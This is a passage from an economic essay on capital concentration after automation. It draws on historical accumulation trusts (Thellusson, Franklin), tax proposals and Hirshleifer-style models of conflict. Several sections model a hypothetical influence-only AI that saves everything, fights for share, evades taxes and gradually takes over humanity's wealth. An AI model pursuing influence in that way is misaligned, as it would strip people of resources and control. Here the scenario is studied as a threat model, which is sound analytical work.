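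The advice to take large risks partly reflects a difference in returns. Trammell and Patel report that private firms hold 19 percent of corporate capital in the United States, up from 8 percent in 2000, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) also includes persistent differences in returns in its model of wealth after automation. These differences favour whoever is already rich, so a small saver might never catch up with a large owner that spends freely. The table above applies to Christiano's one-percent AI only if its returns are about as good as its richer rivals'.

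#### Whether returns stay high enough

The economist Brian Albrecht replied with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He agreed that capital's share of income could rise a great deal, but thought it would reach 100 percent only under extreme assumptions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital can keep growing only if the return on one more machine always exceeds the return savers require plus the machine's yearly loss of value. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If a machine loses 30 percent of its value in a year and savers require 3 percent, it has to earn more than 33 percent, however many machines already exist. Otherwise capital stops growing, perhaps when it earns 70 or 80 percent of income.

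This is a good objection to the claim that wages become negligible, but a weaker one to the claim that patient owners take over. In Becker's model, capital stops growing too, and the most patient household still ends up with all of it. Wages help the others keep up, but not by much if capital's share of income is high. In the earlier example, where capital earned 30 percent of income, everyone else had to reinvest about 30 percent of their income to keep pace with the owner that saved everything. If capital earned 80 percent, they would have to reinvest about 80 percent, which few societies would do voluntarily.

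Returns might also be low because too few buyers want what the machines make. Alex Imas raises this possibility in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* If automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who already have all they want, demand could collapse and the economy could shrink. This seems most likely if owners let their money sit idle. An influence-only owner that spent all its income on more machines, land and power stations would create a lot of demand for those goods, although it might not support businesses that sell consumer goods.

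### Heirs and expropriation

Trammell and Patel also think the occasional heir who squanders everything has been an important limit on how long family fortunes last, and they expect this to become the only limit after automation. They expect owners to look for ways to restrict what their heirs can do with the fortune, as some already do with family trusts.

Dividing a fortune among heirs doesn't reduce the influence of the founder's values if every heir shares them. But suppose the fortune passes to two heirs every thirty years, and only one of them keeps saving everything for the founder's purpose. If the return is 10 percent and a rival saves a tenth of its returns, the fortune grows by a factor of 15 relative to the rival's in thirty years, so losing half of it at the end makes little difference. If the return is 2.5 percent, the factor is only about 2, and the division cancels nearly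 all of the gain. Divided inheritance can therefore restrain savers in a slow economy but not in a fast one. It doesn't restrain an AI system that never dies, because the system never has to pass its fortune to heirs.

Governments, mobs and conquerors also seize fortunes. If the saver in the 51-year example has a 2 percent chance of losing everything each year, it has a 36 percent chance of reaching parity. If the yearly risk is 9 percent, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Since people are more likely to seize a fortune that frightens them, the risk may well rise as the saver catches up.

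Several commentators thought that Trammell and Patel took property rights too much for granted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agreed that their conclusion follows from their premises but found the premises absurd. He doubted that anyone would respect human claims to whole galaxies once AI systems had overtaken people in every kind of work, and he asked why the owners would be human. He argued that if AI systems can own property, the ones told to maximise returns will end up with all the capital, and that if they can't, it becomes very difficult for them to do business.

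Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because a rapid technological transition creates new kinds of capital and AI systems will understand them better than people do. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good AI investment advice. Their view seems reasonable if the AI advisers are loyal, a condition that the strategy-stealing assumption also requires.

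### A tax that cancels the gain

A government could keep the ratio between the two owners' fortunes constant by taxing only the saver's wealth each year at a rate of $(s-h)r$, the gap between the two fortunes' growth rates. If the return is 10 percent and the other owner saves a tenth of its income, the tax is 9 percent of the saver's wealth. This takes 90 percent of the saver's income, the same fraction that the other owner spends on other goods. If the other owner saves half, a tax of 5 percent is enough. Both figures assume that the government spends the revenue instead of adding it to either owner's capital.

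A one-off levy or a flat tax on all capital income delays the saver but does not stop it from catching up. If the government confiscates half of the saver's fortune once, the saver catches up only about eight years later. A flat tax of 50 percent halves the growth rates of both fortunes, so the saver takes 102 years to catch up instead of 51.

A flat tax on capital may also discourage saving by an influence-only owner's rivals but not by the owner itself. Albrecht argues that savers can escape even a worldwide capital tax by consuming more and investing less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. An influence-only owner wouldn't do this, because there is nothing it wants to consume, but its rivals might. Suppose capital returns 10 percent a year and the rivals save half of their income, so the owner's wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than theirs. A flat 50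 percent tax on capital income cuts that gap to 2.5 points. But if the tax leads the rivals to save only a tenth of their income, the gap is 4.5 points, almost as large as it was without the tax.

Some economists would rather tax consumption. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in a simple model of a fully automated economy, but they point out that capital would still become completely concentrated. The tax also wouldn't restrain an owner who cares only about influence, because an owner who consumes nothing wouldn't pay it.

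Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own consumption, so a tax on inheritance should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. But an owner that doesn't die leaves no inheritance to tax. They also suggest a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the one American foundations already face. This would lower $s$ directly, but it is hard to decide what should count as spending, because an owner could meet the requirement by paying for research or political campaigns that increase its influence.

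Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey a wider range of policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect the share of income that comes from physical capital, including computers and robots, to approach 100% after full automation. They conclude that only policies aimed at this capital, such as giving everyone a stake in it or taxing it to pay everyone an income, would reduce inequality for long. Their baseline assumes that everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, so it leaves out the effect of unequal saving. If some recipients sold their stakes to pay for other goods and an influence-only owner bought them, the government would have to keep handing out new ones. Trammell and Patel suggest that a *maximum* rate of spending might be necessary to stop people from permanently running down the assets they and their heirs live on.

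These taxes only work if the capital stays where governments can tax it. Trammell and Patel expect this to become harder to ensure after automation, because factories will no longer need to be near skilled workers and new investment will quickly exceed the existing capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at a 100 percent return. The country that attracts the most capital might also outgrow those that want to sanction it. An AI system that owned capital could be just as hard to tax as a foreign investor, and Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to a country's inhabitants which of the two receives the income.

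The tax also has to continue for as long as the saver keeps saving. If a government stopped collecting the 9 percent tax for twenty years, the saver's share of the world's wealth would rise from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. Restoring the tax would only hold the share at that level, and the saver would have about six times as large a share to use in opposing stronger measures.

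## The Thellusson will and the law against long accumulation

Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, tried to keep his fortune accumulating for decades after his death. He came from a Swiss banking family, moved to London in 1760, and made his money from banking, the sugar trade and loans to slave plantations in the Caribbean. When he died in 1797, his family put the estate at nearly £1 million, but the historian Patrick Polden considers £700,000 more realistic (reported in Seymour and Haggerty 2010, *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall*).

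Thellusson left fairly small legacies to his widow and children. The rest, about £600,000, went to trustees, who had to use all its income to buy more land. Under the terms set out in the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), the accumulation would end only when the last of nine people had died: Thellusson's three sons and the six grandsons who were alive or in the womb at his death. The fund would then go in three equal parts to the eldest male descendant of each son. Thellusson wanted land for the influence it brought and hoped to see his family in the House of Lords. His will denied his living descendants nearly all the benefit of the fortune so that later ones could have more of that influence.

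The public feared how large the fund might grow through compound interest. A report of the family's court case includes an estimate that it would pass £19 million if the last of the nine lived another seventy years and the trustees earned 5 percent. At that rate money doubles about every fourteen years, so £600,000 would double about five times in seventy years, to about £19.2 million.

### The family's challenge and the Act of 1800

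Nine months after Thellusson's death, his family went to court to overturn the trust, in *Thellusson v Woodford*. The trust was hard to challenge because Thellusson had kept within the limit English law already set on how long the dead could tie up property. Under this limit, the *rule against perpetuities*, it must be certain who owns a gift within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift was made. The trust depended on the lives of nine people, all of whom were alive or conceived when Thellusson died.

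Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will unkind and illiberal but ruled it valid in 1799. The House of Lords upheld his decision in 1805. Lord Eldon, by then Lord Chancellor, reasoned that if the law lets someone postpone ownership of a fund for a period, it also lets them add the income to the fund during that period.

Loughborough felt unable to make new law as a judge, so he took a bill to Parliament. He told the Lords that several lawyers already had instructions to draw up similar wills. Lord Hawkesbury warned that one person might come to own enough property to endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800.

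The Act allowed people to order the accumulation of income only for one of four periods:

- the lifetime of the person making the gift;
- 21 years after that person's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death;
- the childhood of anyone who would have a right to the income if they were an adult.

After that, the income went to whoever would have received it without the order to accumulate. At 5 percent, £600,000 becomes about £1.7 million in 21 years, less than a tenth of the £19 million that people feared. The tax described earlier, which offsets a saver's advantage each year, would keep the saver's share from growing. The Act instead let a fortune grow at its full rate for a limited time, then released its income to people who might spend it.

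The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, because Parliament didn't make it retrospective. Something else must have held that trust back.

### Why so little was left

The last of the nine died in 1856, almost sixty years after the trust began. By 1859 the fund was worth little more than half a million pounds. Britain had grown much richer in the meantime, so the trust ended with a smaller share of the country's wealth than it began with, even though it was required to save everything.

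The table separates some of the causes. The middle rows are illustrations, which all start from £600,000.

| Assumption | Final sum |
|---|---|
| 5% a year for 70 years, as in the projection | over £19 million |
| 5% for the 59 years the trust lasted | £10.7 million |
| 3.3% for 59 years | £4.2 million |
| 3.3% for 59 years, less £5,000 a year in costs | £3.3 million |
| What was left in 1859 | little more than £0.5 million |

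The 3.3 percent return is based on the belief of Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, that the estate brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died. The costs come from an 1833 debate on a bill to remove the estate from the supervision of the Court of Chancery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the bill put law costs and management expenses since Thellusson's death at £178,827, or about £5,000 a year. Members disagreed about the current rate, with one saying that £9,000 a year was going to the lawyers and another putting the yearly costs at £3,000.

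Legal costs explain only part of the trust's failure, although legal writers have blamed their own profession for it. The Scottish Law Commission cites Polden's estimate that the litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Even with lost interest added, costs of £5,000 a year explain only about £0.9 million of the shortfall. The starting sum may have been overstated, since the family's valuation included overpriced property and bad debts. The trustees may also have bought land that was a poor investment. William Tooke, who opposed the 1833 bill, said that the trustees had always considered the family's convenience when buying estates, and that much of the money spent on costs had gone to the people with most interest in the suit.

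The estate's income also grew slowly. It was about £25,000 a year by 1833, which implies growth of only about 0.6 percent a year. By the saving-rate formula given earlier, an owner earning 3.3 percent would see income grow that slowly if they reinvested less than a fifth of it and spent the rest. Thellusson had ordered his trustees to save all of the trust's income.

The heirs then spent much of what was left on goods other than influence. One of them, Charles Sabine Augustus Thellusson, used his inheritance to build a new country house at Brodsworth in Yorkshire.

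### Franklin's two centuries

Benjamin Franklin, who died seven years before Thellusson, left a much smaller sum to accumulate for much longer. In 1785 the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour mocked Franklin's optimism in a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. According to a newspaper column by DeLeon (1993), Franklin wrote back to thank him for the idea. Franklin left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each, then worth $4,444.

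The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that Boston's £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, after which it would have grown to £4,061,000. The town would get about a quarter of that and the state the rest.

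Franklin's arithmetic was right, but 5 percent was the most the loans could earn. To average that much, the managers would have had to keep every pound on loan for two hundred years, with no defaults and no expenses. Here is how the two funds did, with his plan converted at the 1790 exchange rate and the growth rates calculated from the sums:

| | Franklin's plan, per city | Boston | Philadelphia |
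|---|---|---|---|
| End of first term | $582,000 | $391,000 (1891) | $172,000 (1907) |
| Kept for second term | $138,000 | about $100,000 | about $39,000 |
| Value in 1990 | $18 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |
| Yearly growth, first term | 5% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Yearly growth, second term | 5% | 3.9% | 4.8% |

Boston's fund grew more slowly than Franklin planned, by less than half a percentage point a year in the first term and about one point in the second, and it finished with only a quarter of the planned sum. Over such long periods, a small shortfall in the yearly return reduces the final sum more than almost any single loss.

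The loans failed partly because the trades changed. *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, a history of the Boston fund, says that by the 1830s many young men were going to work in factories and did not plan to set up on their own. By the middle of the century, hardly anyone wanted a loan. The Boston managers moved the money into savings accounts and a life insurance company. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* claims that they "played the stock market", but the historian Bruce Yenawine told DeLeon that Boston had decided to minimise its risks, which fits better with savings accounts and insurance.

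*Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reports that Whitfield Bell, another historian, attributed Boston's lead to wiser investment. That fits the first term, but in the second Philadelphia's fund seems to have grown faster, and Boston finished ahead because it had started the term with so much more. Yenawine credited Philadelphia with lending to individuals, which he thought was closer to what Franklin wanted. If so, Philadelphia's fund grew slowly in its first century partly because the city acted on Franklin's principles. But Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, also found that managers in both cities failed to keep the money on loan.

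Inflation makes the results look better than they were. Bell thought the original £2,000 might have had the buying power of $1 million in 1990, which would make the two funds' combined $6.5 million worth only six or seven times the gift. In *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps on Giving*, Schwartz (2009) equates £1,000 with only about $100,000 in 2008, which would make the real growth at least five times what Bell's estimate implies. The total would have been about four times as large if Franklin hadn't told the cities to spend three quarters of the money halfway through.

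People also began to fight over the money once it had grown large. Franklin's heirs sued for the Boston fund in 1891 and lost. City officials then disputed who had the right to spend it, until a court replaced most of the managers in 1904. In 1990, the mayor of Philadelphia wanted to spend that city's money on a party with the singer Aretha Franklin, but dropped the plan after public criticism.

### Savers who were no longer there

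Thellusson and Franklin couldn't supervise the people who held their money after they died. The trustees, lawyers, relatives and city officials had aims of their own, and neither founder could dismiss a manager or revise the instructions he had left when circumstances changed. A living owner, a company, or an AI system that manages its own investments can do both. Some actors that save everything would therefore avoid much of what limited these two funds.

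Legislators might respond to other long-term savers as Parliament did to Thellusson. Parliament legislated within three years of his death, when his trust had hardly begun to grow, because people had calculated how large it could become and disliked the result. Legislators can act on a forecast, before a saver is rich enough to resist them. But Thellusson was dead and had few defenders, and even then the new law did not apply to his own trust.

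We can't infer from two famous cases how often such plans fail. People remember Thellusson because his will led to sixty years of litigation and an Act of Parliament, while a family that quietly reinvested its income for a century might have left no lawsuit to study. Also, neither trust operated in an economy where capital earned anywhere near all income. The two cases do show that an order to save everything can produce a much lower saving rate in practice.

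### The rules today

Parliament has since given up most of the protection it adopted in 1800. The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* describe the earlier fear that private hoards might compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown. The Act nevertheless abolished the limit on accumulation for most new trusts in England and Wales. It kept a rule against perpetuities, but with a fixed period of 125 years. *Perpetuities and accumulations* (MacKenzie and Nair, 2020) explains that the older rules still cover wills made before 6 April 2010. Under those rules, few people could order more than 21 years of saving after their death.

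An English private trust can now last longer than the 102 years that the small saver in the earlier table needed to catch up at a 5 percent return. In England today, Thellusson's plan would be easier to carry out than it was in 1797, but Franklin's would probably fail because charitable trusts still face a limit on accumulation. The old limit on accumulation never applied to trusts that companies set up.

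Scotland never had a rule against perpetuities, and an Act of 2024 abolished its limit on accumulation. In extreme cases, its courts can still strike down a trust whose purposes are unreasonable. In 1752 they struck down the settlements of John M'Culloch, a landowner who had tied up his rents for sixty years to build a great estate for his descendants. His immediate heirs, in the court's words, would "in the mean time starve".

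The Scottish Law Commission concluded in a 2010 review that the old worry about landed estates with great political power no longer seemed valid. It took more seriously the objection to "dead hand" control, by which one generation restricts what later ones can do with property. Setting aside the worry about political power was reasonable when wages and taxes kept most fortunes in check, but it would be less reasonable if automation concentrated capital as Trammell and Patel expect.

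Restoring the limits might be difficult, because places compete for trust business. The Commission quoted a report to a minister in Jersey that urged the island to keep its trust law attractive, and thought the same considerations applied to Scotland. In the United States, each state sets its own trust law. Many have extended the permitted period to centuries or abolished the rule against perpetuities, and in some a private trust can now last forever. A founder who dislikes one state's limits can often set up the trust in another, so a legislature that wanted to restrict accumulation as Parliament did in 1800 would need others to act with it.

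## Rivals who divide resources between arms and production

Courts protected the Thellusson and Franklin funds from outsiders who might have taken the money. Where nobody enforces property rights, as between hostile states, actors also have to decide how much to spend on seizing what others produce and on guarding what they produce themselves. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer describes production and conflict as two ways of making a living. Production increases total wealth, while conflict only redistributes it, minus whatever the struggle uses up. He counts lawsuits, strikes and manoeuvres for promotion as conflict too, so "arms" below can mean anything that wins a larger share without adding to the total.

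*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer sides often gain on richer ones in such struggles, because they have reason to put a larger fraction of their resources into the fight. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) gives the Vietnam War as an example. The one-percent AI spent a larger fraction of its resources on influence than humans did because it wanted nothing else. In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side spends a larger fraction on the contest even though both sides want the same thing, income.

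### How the poorer side draws level

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, an online reconstruction of Hirshleifer's model under the same title, sets out the equations. Each side has fixed resources and divides them between productive effort $E$ and fighting effort $F$. The productive efforts combine into a total income of

$$I = A\left(E_1^{1/s} + E_2^{1/s}\right)^s$$

Here $A$ is productivity, and $s$ measures how much the two sides' work complements each other, for instance through trade. All income goes into a common pool. Each side's share of the pool depends on its fighting effort, according to the earlier contest function with exponent $m$. Each side chooses the fighting effort that maximizes its income, given what the other side does.

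In the simplest version, $A$, $s$ and $m$ are all 1, so a unit of productive effort yields a unit of income and each side's share is its fraction of all spending on arms. Suppose the richer side has 60 units and the poorer side has 40. (The numbers here and in the variations below illustrate the model and are not Hirshleifer's.)

If both sides put 30 percent of their resources into arms, the richer side spends 18 units and the poorer side 12. Together they produce 70 units, of which the richer side takes 42 and the poorer side 28. If either side then moves one more unit from production to arms, total income falls to 69. If the poorer side does it, its share rises from 40 to 41.9 percent and its income rises by 0.94. If the richer side does it, its share rises from 60 to 61.3 percent and its income rises by 0.29. The poorer side gains more because it bears only 40 percent of the lost output,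 and because one more unit adds proportionally more to a small army than to a large one.

Both sides therefore spend more, but the poorer side has the stronger reason to. If $T$ is their total spending on arms, the richer side can't gain by changing its own spending when

$$F_2(100 - T) = F_1 T$$

The poorer side's condition is the same with $F_1$ and $F_2$ swapped. Both conditions hold only when each side spends 25 units on arms. Together they then produce 50 units, and each side gets 25. The poorer side started with 40 percent of the resources but gets half of the income, because it spent 63 percent of its resources on arms while the richer side spent 42 percent.

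The poorer side has gained only relative to the richer side. If property had been secure and neither side had needed arms, the poorer side would have had 40 units instead of 25, and the richer side would have had 60.

The poorer side also gains less if the two sides' work is complementary, meaning that each side's work makes the other's more valuable. The side that does less work then gives up more output by moving a unit to arms. With $s$ at 2, the poorer side spends about 22.5 units on arms, the richer side spends about 26.5, and the poorer side's share is 46 percent.

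### When the richer side pulls ahead

Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough. In the model, the exponent $m$ measures decisiveness. With additive production and 100 units in total, each side wants to spend 25 on arms when $m$ is 1, 33 when $m$ is 2, and 40 when $m$ is 4. When $m$ is above 4, a side with only 40 units puts everything into arms, and the richer side can outspend it.

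A side that starts with very little reaches this limit sooner. The table shows the share of income that the poorer side gets when both sides want as much income as possible:

| Exponent $m$ | Poorer side starts with 40% | Starts with 10% | Starts with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 33% | 3% | 0.3% |

In the first column, the richer side improves on its starting share only when the exponent exceeds about 6. In the other columns, the threshold is between 3 and 4. So the paradox holds even when the sides start out quite unequal, but not in contests where a modest lead in arms wins nearly everything.

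Decisive conflict can still be bad for the richer side. With an exponent of 8 and resources initially split 60 to 40, the richer side gets two thirds of the income, but the two sides put so much into arms that only 16 units are left to divide. Its share is about 11 units, less than half of what it got with an exponent of 1.

### A side that cares only about its share

Now suppose that the 40-unit side is an influence-only actor, which wants the largest share it can get and doesn't care how much income there is to divide. It puts all 40 units into arms. The richer side still wants income. At an exponent of 1, its best reply brings total spending on arms to $\sqrt{100 F_2}$, which is about 63 when $F_2$ is 40, so the richer side spends about 23.

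The influence-only side takes 40/63 of the income, or 63 percent. But only its richer rival produces anything, so total income is about 37 units. The influence-only side gets 23, slightly less than the 25 it would have had if it had wanted income, while its rival's income falls from 25 to 13.5. The influence-only side's preference for share over income reduces its rival's income by over six times as much as its own.

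The richer side could do several other things:

| | Spending on arms (60-unit side, 40-unit side) | Income of 60-unit side | Income of 40-unit side | Share of 40-unit side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want income | 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 40-unit side wants only share | 23, 40 | 13.5 | 23 | 63% |
| Same, but richer side matches it | 40, 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both want only share | 60, 40 | 0 | 0 | none left to divide |
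| 40-unit side wants only share, richer side's arms count triple | 18, 40 | 24 | 18 | 43% |

To keep half of the income, the richer side would have to match the 40 units and give up another 3.5 units of its own income. Some people would accept this loss for 13 percentage points more control over the long-run future, but an actor that mainly wants to live well would not. If the richer side also cared only about its share, it could get its proportional share of 60 percent, but there would be no income left to divide. The strategy-stealing argument doesn't apply directly because the total isn't fixed, and copying the rival's spending uses up the income they are fighting over.

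In the last row, each unit the richer side spends counts three times as much as a unit its rival spends. This could happen if the richer side had a *defence advantage*, meaning that holding something takes much less spending than taking it. The influence-only side then ends up barely above the 40 percent it started with, and the richer side's income is almost as high as it would be against an ordinary opponent. A society worried about a single-minded rival might therefore do better to look for cheap ways to protect its output than to match the rival's spending.

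#### Small actors that fight with everything

Being single-minded makes no difference to an actor that starts with less than a quarter of the resources. At an exponent of 1, such an actor puts everything into arms even if it only wants income, because it gains more by taking from the pool than by adding to it. Its share of the income is then the square root of its starting fraction of the resources, so an actor with 9 percent of the resources gets 30 percent of the income, and one with 1 percent gets 10 percent.

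The last of these figures, 9 of the humans' 99 units spent on arms, is close to the tenth that Christiano guessed in the one-percent example. In this model, people don't have to be careless or short-sighted to spend so little. If they want income and their opponent is small, spending more on arms would leave them with less. But the calculation leaves out what may happen after the first contest.

Suppose each side's income in one round becomes its resources in the next, and the humans always make the reply that gives them the most income in the current round. If the AI wanted income too, its share would go from 1 percent to 10, then 32, then 50, and stay there. If it is influence-only, it keeps going:

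| Round | AI's share | Total income | AI's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 2 | 32% | 62 | 19 |
| 3 | 56% | 27 | 15 |
| 4 | 75% | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The AI never produces anything, so there is less to take as it wins more. Growing productivity would slow the decline, and an AI that planned ahead would switch to production once it had a large lead. An actor that never produces is therefore a poor model of one that plans far ahead for influence over the future. Such a planner has reason to care about total output as well as its share, at least if it needs the output to travel, build or hold off a third party.

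### The game in the laboratory

Durham and colleagues tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people, who played for 16 rounds. In some experiments each player kept the same partner throughout, while in others partners changed at random every round. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether players would fight as much as the equilibrium predicts or cooperate to produce a larger total income.

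The players' choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to full cooperation, and the results supported the paradox of power. But players cooperated somewhat. They moved further from the equilibrium when they kept the same partner, and by the sixteenth round they were further from it than on average. When one player fought less than the model predicts, the partner tended to fight less too. Durham and colleagues thought this was consistent with players learning to cooperate.

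This matters because rivals like two large states face each other for decades, and both can gain from a little restraint. If both sides in the 60 and 40 example cut their arms from 25 to 20 units, each gets 30 units of income instead of 25. In later experiments on a similar game, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated play reduced fighting considerably because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy early losses. To reach peace, players first had to send signals that reduced their own earnings.

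An actor that cares only about influence has no reason to show restraint, because the reward is a larger total, which it doesn't value. It might still send peaceful signals if it expected its partner to disarm first. Everyone in the experiments could earn more through peace, so the results don't show how often a group would reach it when one member cared only about its share.

### When gains carry over

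In Hirshleifer's model, both sides choose their arms once. If today's gains help win tomorrow's contests, the poorer side may not catch up.

*Fighting Against the Odds* considers fights over government, in which the winner gains control of the army and police and therefore an advantage in the next fight. In models of a single fight, fighting is most intense between equals. When victory also brings a later advantage, fighting may become more intense as the sides grow more unequal, because each has more at stake than the immediate prize. These unequal fights can be long and severe.

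Even patient actors who foresee the waste may not avoid it. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) studies two actors who each own a share of a "pie". In every period, each actor either enlarges the pie by a fixed amount or tries to increase their own share by a fixed number of percentage points. If both try to increase their share, their efforts cancel out, and neither the pie nor the shares change.

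Suppose two actors each own half of a pie, and one of them can either add 4 units to it or take 5 percentage points of it from the other. If the pie is 20 units, growth is worth 2 units to this actor and grabbing is worth about 1. If the pie is 100 units, growth is still worth 2, but grabbing is worth about 5. In the model, growth always stops eventually, and the actors then defend their shares forever. Patience doesn't prevent this, because both actors can foresee that cooperation will end, and the threat of ending it sooner isn't enough to deter a grab when the pie is large.

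As in the paradox of power, the actor with the smaller share turns to grabbing first, because it gets less of any growth. For a while, the actor with the larger share keeps enlarging the pie, and its share shrinks. This result depends on growth adding a constant amount each period. If the pie grew by a percentage instead, a larger pie would make both growth and grabbing more valuable.

#### Power that lasts

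Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, reaches a much less equal outcome than Hirshleifer. Power in his model is an asset, such as weapons, connections or an organisation, which a family line builds up at a cost, hands down, and has to maintain because it wears away. In each period the players compete for a fixed prize, and player $i$ with power $x_i$ wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j}}$$

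where $\lambda$ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. This is a version of Hirshleifer's difference rule. A little more power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate $\lambda p_i(1-p_i)$, which is highest for a player with an even chance.

Suppose three players have chances of 60, 20 and 20 percent. Then $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for the leader and 0.16 for each of the others, so the leader has the most to gain from more power and pulls further ahead. Papazyan calls the loss of incentive among players far from their rivals the *discouragement effect*. When players are closely matched, they all have a strong incentive and build power at similar rates, so none of them gets ahead. He calls this the *Red Queen effect*, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Building power quickly also takes disproportionately more resources. If the spending needed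 at each moment rises with the square of the pace, closing a gap in half the time takes twice the resources in total.

A society can end up with equal power, a dictator, or an oligarchy in which a few players are equal and the rest have nothing. Papazyan's main result is that equality becomes unstable once the population is large enough. With two equal players, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but with ten it is 0.09 and with a hundred about 0.01. Most players then have so little to gain that they stop maintaining their power, and only dictatorships and sufficiently narrow oligarchies remain stable. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that dictators also become stronger without limit as societies grow.

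Hirshleifer and Papazyan disagree about who gains partly because they make different assumptions about what a player gives up to gain power. In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side fights harder because it gives up less output by doing so. Papazyan's players don't produce anything, so a weak player has no such advantage, and under his contest rule a player far behind gets little from a small increase in power. Hirshleifer's model better fits a war of attrition in which small forces do a lot of damage, while Papazyan's may better fit a struggle over who controls a party machine.

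Papazyan concludes that today's trends toward oligarchy will not correct themselves. A theoretical model cannot establish this, because it shows what follows from its assumptions, not whether any particular country meets them. He also writes that the results change when players are patient enough, though he does not consider the change insightful. That exception is important for control of the long-run future, because an influence-only actor is about as patient as an actor can be. A weak player in the model stops building power when another unit would take more resources than it would win back in prizes, but an influence-only actor has no other use for its resources, so it could keep building and overtake rivals who had stopped.

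#### Resources a society can spare

In *Anti-Malthus* (2013), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica ask which kinds of society survive if societies expand mainly through conflict. They conclude that the survivors are those that generate the most *free resources* and use them to build state power. Free resources are the output left after people have been fed and given enough reason to work, and after elites and others have taken their share.

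The society that spends the largest fraction of its output on arms does not necessarily spend the most on them. Suppose a society would produce 100 units if its rulers took nothing, and output falls by one unit for every percentage point of output that they take. If they take 90 percent, they get 90 percent of 10 units, or 9. If they take half, they get half of 50 units, or 25, which is the maximum. Rulers who cared only about conquest would therefore leave people half of what they produce, and would still lose to a larger or richer society that could raise 30 units for arms by taking a much smaller share.

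Under this theory, rich and populous societies have an advantage that they lack under the paradox of power. The theory also suggests that selection doesn't necessarily favour misery, because a society needs productive people to have anything to spare. But people's welfare matters here only as far as it adds to free resources. If machines could do the work without wages or food, the same pressure might favour societies that spent very little on people.

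### What Soviet arms bought

The Cold War offers a rough test of these ideas, since a smaller economy tried to match a larger one in arms for four decades. Outsiders had to estimate Soviet military spending because the published budget left most of it out. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, from 6–8 percent of output to 11–13 percent, mainly because Soviet forces cost more than analysts had thought, not because they were larger. The CIA's estimates for the 1980s were around 15–17 percent, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later put the figure at about 20 percent. The United States spent about 9 percent at the height of the Vietnam War, about 5 percent in the late 1970s and about 6 percent in the mid-1980s.

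A modified version of Hirshleifer's model produces a similar pattern. The two superpowers couldn't seize most of each other's output, so suppose each side keeps four fifths of what it produces and they contest only the other fifth. If one side has twice the resources of the other, each spends 5 units on arms out of combined resources of 100. That is 7.5 percent of the larger side's resources and 15 percent of the smaller side's. The one-fifth figure is arbitrary and affects the level of spending, but the smaller side's burden is twice as heavy whatever the fraction. If the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, as many estimates suggest, the model predicts a Soviet burden about twice the American one, and the actual ratio in the 1980s was at least that high.

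The smaller side gains little in this version. It starts with 33 percent of the resources and ends with 35 percent of the income, because most output is out of reach. The Soviet Union gained more than that in military terms. It reached rough nuclear parity with the United States by the early 1970s, and by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads to America's roughly 23,000. It also kept control of much of Eastern Europe until 1989. These were large gains in influence for an economy of its size, but by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had lost its alliance and broken up.

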